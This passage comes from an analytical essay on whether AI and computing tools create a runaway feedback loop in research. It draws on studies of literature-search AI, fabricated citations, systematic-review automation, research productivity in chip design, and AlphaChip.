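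Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated the colour-naming experiment in a project that retested 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and it was one of the eight that failed to replicate. This doesn't settle whether people remember less of what a computer saves, because the project did not repeat the experiment that tested this. But even if they do, forgetting trivia is a small loss, and people have relied on written notes in the same way for thousands of years.

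Research ideas often come from noticing that two facts fit together, which is hard to do when the researcher remembers neither. Relying on retrieval tools might therefore make researchers worse at noticing such connections, rather than leaving that ability unchanged. None of these experiments tested this, since recalling trivia and naming colours have little to do with how a scientist forms a hypothesis.

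### Fish oil and cold fingers

A search can sometimes connect facts that were published separately. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome without doing any laboratory work. In people with this condition, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes tighten until the skin turns white and numb. One group of papers reported that patients tend to have unusually thick blood and platelets that clump too readily. Another group, on diet, reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups hardly ever cited each other. *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson, 1986) combined the findings and suggested that fish oil might help patients.

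Three years later, Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah (1989) reported a trial in which they gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil. Among patients with Raynaud's alone, those taking fish oil could tolerate cold for longer before an attack. Patients whose Raynaud's resulted from another disease did not improve. The trial was small, but it supports Swanson's hypothesis, whether or not his paper prompted it.

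This is an unusually pure case of discovery by retrieval, because every fact was already in print and all that was missing was a reader who had seen both groups of papers. It also shows the limits of retrieval. The databases of the 1980s could find papers on fish oil and papers on Raynaud's, but Swanson had to notice that one group described a problem and the other a remedy. Doctors then had to recruit patients and observe how they responded to cold, which no search engine can speed up very much.

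Swanson and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser then turned the discovery into a tool called Arrowsmith, a program that takes two sets of articles and lists the words and phrases that their titles share. A user can look through the list for links that nobody has followed up. So a successful search led directly to a better way of searching, as the feedback loop requires. But this is one turn of the loop, and the standard example of the method is still the fish oil link, which Swanson found before the program existed.

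### Does the gain return to the search engine?

Google is a more consequential case. Sergey Brin and Larry Page developed it as graduate students at Stanford, within a research project on digital libraries. Their ranking method treats a link to a web page rather like a citation to a paper, an idea they adapted from earlier research on citations. People who study retrieval now use Google to find papers on retrieval, so premise 2 holds here, as it did in Engelbart's laboratory. This does not show how much sooner a better search engine arrives because its makers can search well.

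None of the studies above measures this. Furman and colleagues counted all patents near a library, without asking whether any improved a catalogue or index. The studies of Bitnet followed electrical engineers and university inventors, some of whom may have worked on networks, but did not measure whether the engineers who joined Bitnet built better networks afterwards. Thompson and Hanley traced Wikipedia's influence on chemistry papers, which seldom help people improve encyclopedias. To trace the loop, a researcher would have to give some developers of search tools better access than others, compare how fast their tools improved, and repeat the comparison with the improved tools.

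Without such a study, the time figures allow a rough estimate of the gain, k. Suppose that developers of search engines once spent 20% of their time on retrieval, and that web search has cut that time by the same ratio as in the Michigan experiment. Retrieval would then take about 7% of the total time their work now requires. This share is β in the growth law, so if λ is 1 and φ is 0, k is also about 0.07. The feedback would make search engines improve about 8% faster than they would without it.

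If the share started at 85% instead of 20%, it would be 64% after web search, and k would be 0.64, enough to make progress nearly three times as fast. But this assumes that searching took up all the time Licklider counted and that every step became three times faster. If later discoveries were harder to make, with φ at −1, both values of k would be halved. In every case k is below 1, and it shrinks as search improves.

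The estimate leaves out the value of finding things that people would otherwise have missed. Evidence from the patent libraries suggests this value is real, since an 18% rise in patenting is a large effect for a collection of documents. But that rise came from giving inventors a complete collection where they had had almost nothing nearby. A feedback loop would need each later improvement to add about as much again, which becomes less likely once most researchers can reach most of the literature from their desks.

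New retrieval tools can also undermine the sources they depend on. Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25* reports that human visits to Wikipedia fell by about 8% in some months of 2025 from a year earlier. The Wikimedia Foundation and outside researchers attribute part of the fall to AI search, which answers questions without sending people to the source page. Volunteers write and check Wikipedia's pages, and most presumably started as readers. If fewer readers eventually mean fewer volunteers, the tools that summarise Wikipedia will have less reliable material to draw on.

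## AI systems that search and read the literature

Swanson had to read the papers on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome himself to see how they were connected. Some AI systems now do part of that reading with a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text. The model takes in passages from many papers and writes an answer that cites them. These systems do some of the reading and comparing that a search engine leaves to the researcher, so they could raise p, the share of research that tools speed up.

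### From a question to a cited answer

OpenScholar is a convenient example because its developers released its code, data and model. As Asai, He and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenScholar*, they started with 45 million open-access papers and cut them into blocks of 250 words. Software then converted each block into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that blocks on the same subject get similar numbers even if their wording differs. When someone asks a question, the system:

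1. converts the question into numbers in the same way, fetches the 100 closest blocks, and adds results from an academic search engine and the web;
2. ranks these passages with a slower model that compares each one directly with the question, and keeps about ten;
3. writes a draft answer with citations to the passages;
4. lists up to three faults in the draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises;
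5. checks that every claim that needs support has a citation, and adds any that are missing.

A search engine doesn't do the last three steps. Given Licklider's six experiments on speech and noise, for example, an AI system that reads the literature could find how each experimenter defined the ratio and list the definitions side by side.

The answers still depend heavily on the search. Asai and colleagues scored citations out of 100, based on how many claims had proper support and how many citations were relevant. When they removed the ranking model in step 2, their small version's score on computer science questions fell from 48 to 28.

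The basic design is older than OpenScholar. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* describes PaperQA, which searched for papers, gathered evidence and wrote an answer, repeating the first two steps if it had too little evidence. Its developers tested it on 50 multiple-choice questions. In 2024, OpenScholar's developers compared OpenScholar with other systems, including PaperQA's successor, PaperQA2. They reported that OpenScholar scored higher than PaperQA2 for correctness, though they had to run PaperQA2 without papers behind paywalls.

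### How good are the answers?

In the most demanding test of OpenScholar, PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote and answered 108 questions about recent research in their own fields. They could use search engines but not language models, and each answer took 56 minutes on average. Other experts then compared these answers with AI-generated ones. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 70% of the time when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 51% of the time when it used a much smaller model. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o without search only 32% of the time.

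The experts mostly credited OpenScholar with broader coverage, but they rated the small model's answers less well organised than the human ones. A summary can cost less than a penny, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026).

The test gives only a rough idea of the time saved. Each evaluator spent about five minutes on a comparison, so a researcher who could trust an answer after five minutes would get it about 11 times faster than by writing it. But five minutes is enough to judge which answer looks better and probably not enough to check the sources, which a citation score of 48 suggests is necessary. When *Nature* published the work in February 2026, Nature Asia (2026) reported the developers' warning that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

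Language models often invent references with plausible titles and authors, a well-known problem that OpenScholar solved. GPT-4o without search invented 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% of those in biomedicine, while the small version of OpenScholar invented none. Its citations point to passages it has fetched, which makes an invented paper much less likely.

The rate at which language models fabricate references varies so much between tests that no single figure describes them all. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters (2026)* cites an early study by Walters and Wilder, in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents (2026)* cites a comparison of 13 models with rates from 14% to 95%. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 but did worse in the OpenScholar test than GPT-4 did in Walters and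 Wilder's study, probably because the OpenScholar questions were more specialised.

Commercial systems with web access do better, but they also invent sources. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were invented.

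"Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented an average of 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a single search. But the two agents tested differed widely. Google's invented 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%, so longer research doesn't necessarily lead to more invented sources.

Rao and colleagues also gave three models from the same companies a short program that checks whether a web address works. The share of confirmed broken addresses fell below 1% for all three, although the program could not classify many addresses because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. A smaller model with the same program kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. These results are for models from 2025 and show only whether a page exists, not whether the page supports the claim.

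### Twelve medical reviews in two days

A systematic review tries to find every study that bears on a question, such as whether a drug works, and combine their results by fixed rules. It often takes more than a year. Reviewers write down in advance which studies count and what data to take from each, which makes a review easier to automate than most reading.

*Automation of systematic reviews with large language models* (Cao et al., 2025) compared a system called otto-SR with graduate-level researchers. In screening, where reviewers go through thousands of search results to find eligible studies, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the eligible studies and the humans kept 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the ineligible ones. When extracting data from the studies, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and the humans were right 79.7% of the time.

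The team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. According to a later version of the preprint, the system found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had found 64. Some of the extra studies may have been published after the original reviews. The new analyses changed the conclusion about statistical significance in three reviews.

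Cao and colleagues first reported that otto-SR did this in two days, compared with about 12 work-years by traditional methods. That would be a more than thousandfold speed-up. The later version of the preprint omits the comparison, though a conference abstract of the same title repeats the two-day figure. That figure probably covers only the system's running time, because two people checked its output before the team relied on the results.

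That checking could be substantial. The 12 reviews had 146,276 search results to screen. If otto-SR wrongly kept 2.1% of them, the rate in the earlier test, people would have to weed out about 3,000 irrelevant papers. This is far less work than screening every result, but it would take much longer than two days. By the bottleneck formula, the checking would then limit the overall speed.

### Ten Erdős problems

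The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, using ChatGPT to write its code, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). He labelled a problem "open" if he didn't know of a solution.

In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 had helped find solutions to ten problems the site listed as open and partial progress on eleven more. He and a colleague, Mehtaab Sawhney, had been using it to search the literature. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Many readers took this to mean the model had proved ten new theorems.

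Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he hadn't known about. Weil deleted his post. In her Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) dismissed the result as answers that the model had scraped off the internet and regurgitated.

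That dismissal goes too far, because the answers had been hard to find. Bloom, a specialist, had spent two years cataloguing these problems and had missed all ten. An old paper may state a problem in different notation, or prove a more general result without mentioning Erdős. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5 (2025)*, a collection of case studies, attributes such successes to the model's ability to match underlying concepts rather than words. The Michigan experiment used everyday questions, so it did not involve this difficulty.

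In the following months, according to a web page started by the mathematician Terence Tao, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly through literature search of the same sort. These examples are easy to verify, because a mathematician can read the old proof, but they don't establish a success rate or the time saved. Estimating those would require knowing how many problems people tried, how many false leads they followed, and how many solutions a person could have found in the same time.

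Language models have since also produced original proofs. Physics World reports that a user named Price solved Erdős problem 1196 by prompting a language model. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a test of how well AI systems solve Erdős problems, and counts 652 of the 1,217 on Bloom's site as unsolved.

The difference between finding an existing solution and producing a new one matters for feedback, because a system that searches the literature can only recover what somebody has already written down. The stock of forgotten results is limited, so once a good system has gone through the old papers, later systems will find fewer. Bloom hoped that clearing up the obscure problems would leave a core of difficult ones. A better search engine for old proofs will not help much with that core unless it combines partial results that nobody has put together.

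### More papers from each author

If AI speeds up research, scientists who use it should produce more, and they do, at least in numbers of papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review. They appeared between January 2018 and June 2024 in three repositories: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law).

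To identify authors who used a language model, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the two versions. They then looked for the same differences in later abstracts. After an author's first abstract with these signs, output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to similar authors whose abstracts showed no such signs. Gains reached 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, presumably because writing in English takes them longer.

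The models may not have caused the whole increase. An author counts as a user only after posting a paper with the telltale words, and authors are more likely to post one during a productive spell. The models of the time were also better at writing than at research, so much of the real gain probably came from faster writing.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that good writing had become a worse guide to good research. They measured the complexity of preprints' writing by sentence and word length, and checked which preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI assistance, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, in 2024.

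The study's best evidence on literature search comes from Microsoft's addition of a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023. The team compared people who reached arXiv through Bing with people who reached it through Google, before and after the change. Relative to Google users, Bing users began to open books 26% more often and to open somewhat newer and less-cited papers. Authors who adopted language models shifted their citations in the same direction. These results count against the fear that AI search would send everyone to the same famous papers, although the comparison covers everyone who came from Bing, whether or not they used the chatbot.

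Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about AI's effect on the range of science in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. Earlier work by James Evans, one of the coauthors, suggested that online journals had narrowed scholarship. The study, which *Nature* later accepted, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified which papers used AI from their titles and abstracts, and human experts checked a sample.

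Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. They also began leading research projects about 1.4 years earlier. To measure the range of a sample of papers, the team converted each paper into a list of numbers, much as OpenScholar does, and calculated how far apart the papers were. The range was 4.6% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many researchers were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results.

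Most of the AI in the study is older machine learning that scientists use to analyse data, such as software that finds patterns in images, so it would be a mistake to blame this narrowing on AI that reads the literature. Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data strongly influenced where scientists used AI, so the AI papers clustered in fields with plenty of data. A chemist who asks a chatbot for related work has no such reason to stay in those fields. The threefold difference in output also comes from comparing different people, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully establish cause.

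### More papers to read

Tools that help researchers read papers also help them write papers, which gives other researchers more to read. If a researcher spends 30% of her time on the literature and a tool doubles her speed at it, she gets her work done about 1.18 times as fast. But if the same tool leads other researchers to write 50% more papers, and she has to look through 50% more to keep up, she works only 1.08 times as fast as she did without the tool, so she loses more than half the gain.

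This would be acceptable if the additional papers contained as many discoveries as earlier ones. But Kusumegi and colleagues' results suggest that many of them look better than they are, and readers can no longer skip them because they are clumsily written. In the growth law, a large number of weak papers lowers φ, because they make the next discovery harder to reach without adding much to build on. AI systems could do some of the sorting, but if reviewers have to check the systems' output, as in the medical reviews, the growth in papers will still add to their work.

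Invented references have also begun to enter the literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. Some references fail the check because of ordinary mistakes, so they measured how far the failure rate had risen since language models became common. By August 2025, the excess was about 1 in 250 references on arXiv and 1 in 50 on SSRN. For all of 2025, they estimated about 147,000 invented references across the four collections.

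Most of the invented references were scattered thinly through papers that otherwise looked normal. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When bioRxiv preprints later appeared in journals, 85% of their invented references were still there. Researchers who cited invented references had also increased their output faster than comparable researchers, roughly doubling it on arXiv relative to that group.

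An invented reference wastes the time of anyone who tries to find it, but at 1 in 250 it is still a minor nuisance. A real paper cited for something it doesn't show is harder to detect and could do more damage, and this audit would not have counted it. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with invented references favoured already prominent scientists in their real ones. Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite among users of language models in general. Perhaps careless users accept the famous names that a model suggests, while others use it to find work they would have missed.

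### Do AI developers gain?

These tools can create a feedback loop only if they help the people who build AI. The two large studies of research output provide little evidence on whether they do. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics. Kusumegi and colleagues left the core fields of AI out of their analysis of output because AI research was growing rapidly for other reasons.

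AI researchers use language models when they write papers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* cites an analysis of 100 invented references in 53 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in the field. Two-thirds of these references were completely fabricated. They are evidence of careless use, but they don't show whether language models helped the researchers find useful work faster.

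The opposite effect, of better AI on literature tools, is much easier to see. When Asai and colleagues replaced OpenScholar's small model with GPT-4o, its correctness score on computer science questions rose from 51 to 58. Developers can swap in a new model soon after it comes out, so the generation time on this side of the loop can be short. *Now in Nature* (2026), from Ai2, the research institute that helped build OpenScholar, describes two successors, one of which searches in several steps.

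OpenScholar helped improve itself. Its developers had the system write answers to questions about published papers, then trained the small model on about 130,000 examples, including these answers. Training raised the model's correctness by about 2 points out of 100 and its citation score by about 6. This is feedback in the sense of premise 2, but it was one round with a modest gain, and people designed the process.

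The more time AI developers spend finding and reading papers, the more literature tools could speed up AI development. If developers spend 10% of their time on this, a tool that made it ten times faster would speed up their work by about 10%, and finding and reading papers would then take only about 1% of their time. On the assumptions used for search engines, k for later improvements would be about 0.01. If developers spent 30% of their time this way, the same tool would speed up their work by 37%, and k would then be 0.04.

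As with search engines, these figures leave out the value of finding things developers would otherwise have missed, such as an old algorithm in a forgotten statistics paper.

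## Computers that help design computers

Software running on earlier generations of chips does most of the detailed work of designing new ones, whereas literature tools affect a small part of an AI developer's day. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, and engineers laid them out by hand. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion, which would take one person about 6,600 years to draw at one per second.

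Premise 2 is certainly true here, because engineers could not design today's computers without computers. But a tool can be indispensable and still have a low gain. Chip designers also need electricity, yet a better power station would hardly speed up their work. To assess the loop, we need to know how much each improvement in computers speeds up the next one.

### From specification to silicon

Engineers begin designing a new chip by specifying what it should do, how fast it should run and how much power it should use. They compare plans by simulating them on existing computers. They then write a detailed description in a language such as Verilog, which resembles a programming language but describes circuits. People still make most of the decisions at this stage.

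Logic synthesis turns the description into a list of logic gates (small circuits that each do one simple operation) and the connections between them. Engineers used to do this themselves, but commercial programs took over most of the job from the late 1980s. Layout software then places every gate and routes every wire. Engineers usually arrange the largest blocks. If signals arrive too late, they change the design and run the software again.

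Verification checks that the design does what its designers intended. Computers simulate the chip in operation and can prove some of its properties mathematically, but people decide what to check. Mistakes are expensive. In 1994 a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million. Verification is still difficult. In a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects got a working product from their first manufacturing run.

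Making chips also depends on computers. To print features smaller than the wavelength of the light they use, engineers must distort the pattern on each mask, the stencil the light passes through. Calculating these distortions takes enormous computing power, and Nvidia claims its processors can do it 40 times faster than ordinary ones. But the silicon still has to go through hundreds of steps in the factory, which take about three months, and a factory for the most advanced chips costs billions of dollars and takes years to build.

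One cycle of this loop usually takes several years, and better software shortens only some of the steps. The three months that chips spend in the factory would be enough to rule out infinite growth by a finite date, according to the theorem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

In the late 1990s the American industry consortium SEMATECH estimated that the number of transistors a designer could handle in a month was growing by 21% a year. Much of that improvement came from better software. But the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58% a year, so designing the largest possible chip from scratch would have taken about 30% more work each year.

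### Eighteen times the research effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurement of whether better tools keep up with harder problems. It defines research productivity as the growth rate that research achieves divided by the number of researchers. If productivity is constant, the same number of researchers can keep a technology growing at the same percentage rate forever.

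For chips, they start from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows continuously at 35% a year. To measure research effort, they add up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment, then divide by the average earnings of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, though some of it paid for equipment.

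Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold while transistor numbers kept growing at about the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

The size of the fall depends on which research spending is counted. An earlier version of the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), gives a factor of 8 when each firm's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26 under a broader definition. Counting only Intel's spending gives 347, but that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since the company accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

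For the United States economy as a whole, the measure of progress is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and equipment don't explain. This growth has slowed somewhat since the 1930s while research effort has risen 23-fold, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The measure of research effort is rather broad, because it also includes spending on software, books, music and films.

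These falls in productivity matter for augmentation because the researchers' tools were improving the whole time. An engineer in 2014 had simulation, layout software, the web and a far more powerful computer than her predecessor had in 1971. Productivity still fell 18-fold, and without these tools it would presumably have fallen further.

### How far was the loop from running away?

Bloom and colleagues also estimate how quickly research productivity falls as a technology improves. In their model, each doubling of the technology divides research productivity by 2 to the power d. (They call this exponent β, but β in the growth law already means the help that tools give researchers.) Their 2017 estimates of d are 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy.

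In the growth law, a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth only if βλ + φ is at least 1. With λ = 1, as Bloom and colleagues assume, d is exactly how far the sum fell short:

β + φ = 1 − d.

| | Chips, 1971–2014 | US economy since the 1930s |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the technology | 35% a year | about 1.5% a year |
| Fall in research productivity | 6.8% a year | about 5% a year |
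| Shortfall, d | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| β + φ, including the help tools already gave | 0.8 | −2.4 |
| Extra productivity per researcher needed from each doubling | 15% | more than tenfold |

The bottom row shows how much stronger augmentation would have to have been. Each time the number of transistors on a chip doubled, the industry increased its research effort by about 15%. To reach the threshold, each doubling would have had to make each researcher 15% more productive, on top of whatever help it already gave. The economy was much further from the threshold, since each doubling of its productivity would have had to make researchers more than ten times as productive as it actually did.

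Even the small shortfall in chips has a large effect over time. If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, then with d at 0.2, the number of transistors on a chip would have grown by a factor of about a thousand by 2014, instead of about three million. Growth would also have been slowing, and the next doubling would have taken about eight years instead of two.

These figures give only the sum of β and φ, so we can't calculate the gain, k, from them alone. If we measure tool quality by transistor numbers, k equals β / (β + d). With β at 0.5, k would be 0.71 for chips and 0.13 for the whole economy. If tools only speed up existing steps, β can't exceed 1, so k would be at most 0.83 for chips and 0.23 for the economy.

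A gain of 0.71 would make chips improve about three and a half times as fast as they would without feedback. Most of Moore's law could therefore have come from computers helping people improve computers, but the loop would still have depended on hiring more researchers. Nobody has measured β directly, though, and if β was only 0.05, k would have been 0.2.

### Objections to the measurement

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions why anyone should expect exponential growth. After 25 doublings, the next one takes a chip from 32 million times its original density to 64 million, so it is not surprising that it needs more researchers than the first doubling did. In absolute terms, each researcher has become far more productive, because the industry now adds millions of times as many transistors per doubling with about 18 times the effort.

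This is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but it doesn't support a runaway loop. With β + φ at 0.8, a constant workforce would add more transistors each year than the year before, but the percentage growth rate would keep falling.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make the most serious recent challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They argue that Bloom and colleagues infer what happened to ideas from research spending and economic growth. To measure ideas more directly, Fort and colleagues matched patents to confidential census records covering every American firm with employees from 1977 to 2021.

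Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017, though they fell among publicly traded firms, which are easier to study. The increase in patents associated with spending 10% more on research also grew, from 2.6% in the late 1970s to 4.8% by the 2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its later productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but productivity growth from other causes declined.

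Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and the ideas that firms don't patent might have become scarcer. Their findings are also much more relevant to the economy than to chips, because the number of transistors on a chip directly measures technical progress. If something other than a shortage of ideas is holding back the economy, such as weak competition or regulation, it would hold back a feedback loop too, so their results change the likely reason the economy is far from runaway growth more than they change how far it is.

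*The Rising Returns to R&D*, another study based on census data, finds that research by American manufacturers has also become more productive since 1976. It also reports that rivals now displace each firm's innovations sooner. Research could therefore be profitable for a firm while adding less to overall progress, since part of the profit comes from replacing a rival's recent invention.

Measurement error would have to be large to reverse the findings on research productivity. Research effort typically doubles every 10 to 15 years. According to Bui's (2025) slides on the published article, Bloom and colleagues reply that constant productivity would therefore require true growth rates to double just as often. Statisticians might underestimate growth by a percentage point, but they would surely notice if it accelerated that much.

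### The burden of knowledge

One explanation for falling productivity is that researchers have more to learn before they can discover anything. The economist Benjamin Jones, who is not the Jones of the chip study, called this the "burden of knowledge" in a 2009 paper. He found that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams. Someone who starts original research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of her research career. If she specialises to save time, she needs colleagues who know the rest, and they all have to spend time explaining things to one another.

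Better tools can increase how much people have to learn. A circuit designer in 1971 had to understand transistors and drafting, while a designer today has to understand a much more complicated chip and the software used to design it. Tools also reduce this burden when they let people use knowledge without learning it. Logic synthesis, for example, lets an engineer design a processor without working out each gate. The 21% annual rise in designers' output suggests that this second effect has been very large in chip design. It is probably weaker in fields where researchers can't as easily use one another's work without understanding the details.

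Learning happens largely in the brain, so it is part of the hidden labour that earlier tools didn't speed up. An AI tutor that halved the time needed to reach the frontier would raise φ, and so would an assistant that gave reliable information about neighbouring fields. Both would make past discoveries less of an obstacle to later ones.

### Is Intel already a superintelligence?

Ramez Naam, a software engineer and novelist, argued in 2010 that superhuman intelligences already exist, in the form of people working together with computers and shared stores of knowledge. Vinding quotes him at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam's main example is Intel, which uses large teams of people and computers to design its processors. The new processors go into Intel's own computers, which can then run better simulations and take over more of the design work. This is the kind of self-improving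 intelligence that people expect to explode, but Intel's percentage growth slowed as it got bigger. Naam concluded that other forces tend to slow positive feedback.

However, sales and staff numbers are a poor test of the loop. A company can stop growing because it runs out of customers, even if its engineers are improving their tools faster than ever. Intel also sold its best chips to everyone, including its rivals, so the feedback spread across the industry. Intel has since lost its manufacturing lead to TSMC of Taiwan, while chips have kept improving. The industry-wide figures on research effort support Naam's conclusion better than his example does, because they compare improvements in chips with the work that went into them.

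Vinding points out that people have always used their latest tools to build the next ones, and that any one company depends on suppliers all over the world. If a million times as many agents suddenly started writing software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy, and getting more would require improving mines, factories and power grids as well. He therefore thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can.

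The obvious reply to both is that people remained the slow step. Intel's computers became thousands of times faster, but the engineers who decided what to build and worked out why a test had failed did not. Naam's example shows that a loop containing people can avoid running away, but not what would happen if machines did the engineers' thinking too.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) try to estimate that second case in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* They agree that the feedback was weak when they wrote, because people did almost all the thinking that went into improving AI. Their measure, r, is the number of times a technology doubles when the total research put into it doubles. For chip technology, they start with an r of about 5, which corresponds to a shortfall (1/r) of 0.2.

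If AI systems did all the research, doubling computing power could double the number of researchers. In the growth law, this would add 1 to β, five times as much as the chip loop needs. Davidson and colleagues reduce r to about 3 because thinking is only part of hardware research, then double it because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI. They lower it again because the easier discoveries are running out and experts think current chip technology is nearing fundamental limits. They give no final figure, but they think r is still likely to be comfortably above 1, the threshold for acceleration. They put the chance that this loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 65%, ignoring regulation and other human obstacles.

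So the same figures that count against a runaway feedback loop that includes people make one without them look plausible. This prediction is much less secure than the historical record, though. Davidson and colleagues present it as a rough research note, and the estimate of r comes from a period when firms could also buy more laboratories and equipment as their research grew. Vinding's objection still applies to the factories. Davidson and colleagues answer that robots could eventually build chip factories, which would make the factories part of the loop, but that changes the question from augmentation to a fully automated economy.

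In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, a reply to two later essays by Naam, the novelist William Hertling (2014) compares the dispute to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several uncertain probabilities. He says he doesn't think that he is right and Naam is wrong, because nobody knows the probabilities well enough. There is less uncertainty about the chip loop with people in it, which has decades of data, but his comparison still fits the automated version.

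### Vinge's test

In his 1993 essay, Vinge described what people would see if the singularity were not going to happen. Hardware would become very powerful, but its performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to improve it much further.

Part of this prediction came true almost on schedule. John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* (2017) shows that the speed of a single processor grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, but by only 3.5% a year after 2015. But the cause of the slowdown was mostly heat. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so faster chips would have become too hot. Instead, they put several processors on each chip, and later built specialised AI chips that do thousands of calculations at once. The number of transistors on a chip kept rising.

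Hardware's history therefore isn't a clear test. Engineers automated most of the routine design work, and one important measure of performance levelled off anyway. Where they could not automate the work, the industry hired more people, a possibility Vinge left out of his forecast. Adding researchers can keep chips improving for decades despite a failure to automate, so rising research effort is a better warning sign of that failure than chip speed.

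### AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve

Google has used AI for some of the chip design work that engineers were still doing themselves. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021), by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues at Google, describes a system, later named AlphaChip, that decides where to put a chip's largest blocks. It places them one at a time and gets a score based mainly on how long and how crowded the wires are. Over many attempts, it learns to produce layouts that score well. The team reported that it took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those that engineers spent months on. Google used it on the TPU, its own AI chip, so AI was helping to design the kind of chip that AI runs on.

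Other specialists disputed how well the method worked. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and their colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce it in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They found that commercial software and simulated annealing generally did as well or better. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, makes random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones. Igor Markov, of the design-software company Synopsys, criticised the *Nature* paper for leaving out data that others would need to check it.

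Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had skipped training AlphaChip on other chips first, and had given it much less computing power. Skipping that training is a serious flaw in the replication, since learning from earlier chips was the main point of the method. *Nature* investigated the complaints and let the paper stand, with an addendum. Google has also reported that AlphaChip's layouts for a 2024 TPU used 6.2% less wire on average than those by Google's engineers. But the TPU designs are secret, so outsiders can't repeat that comparison or test the best rival software on the same blocks.

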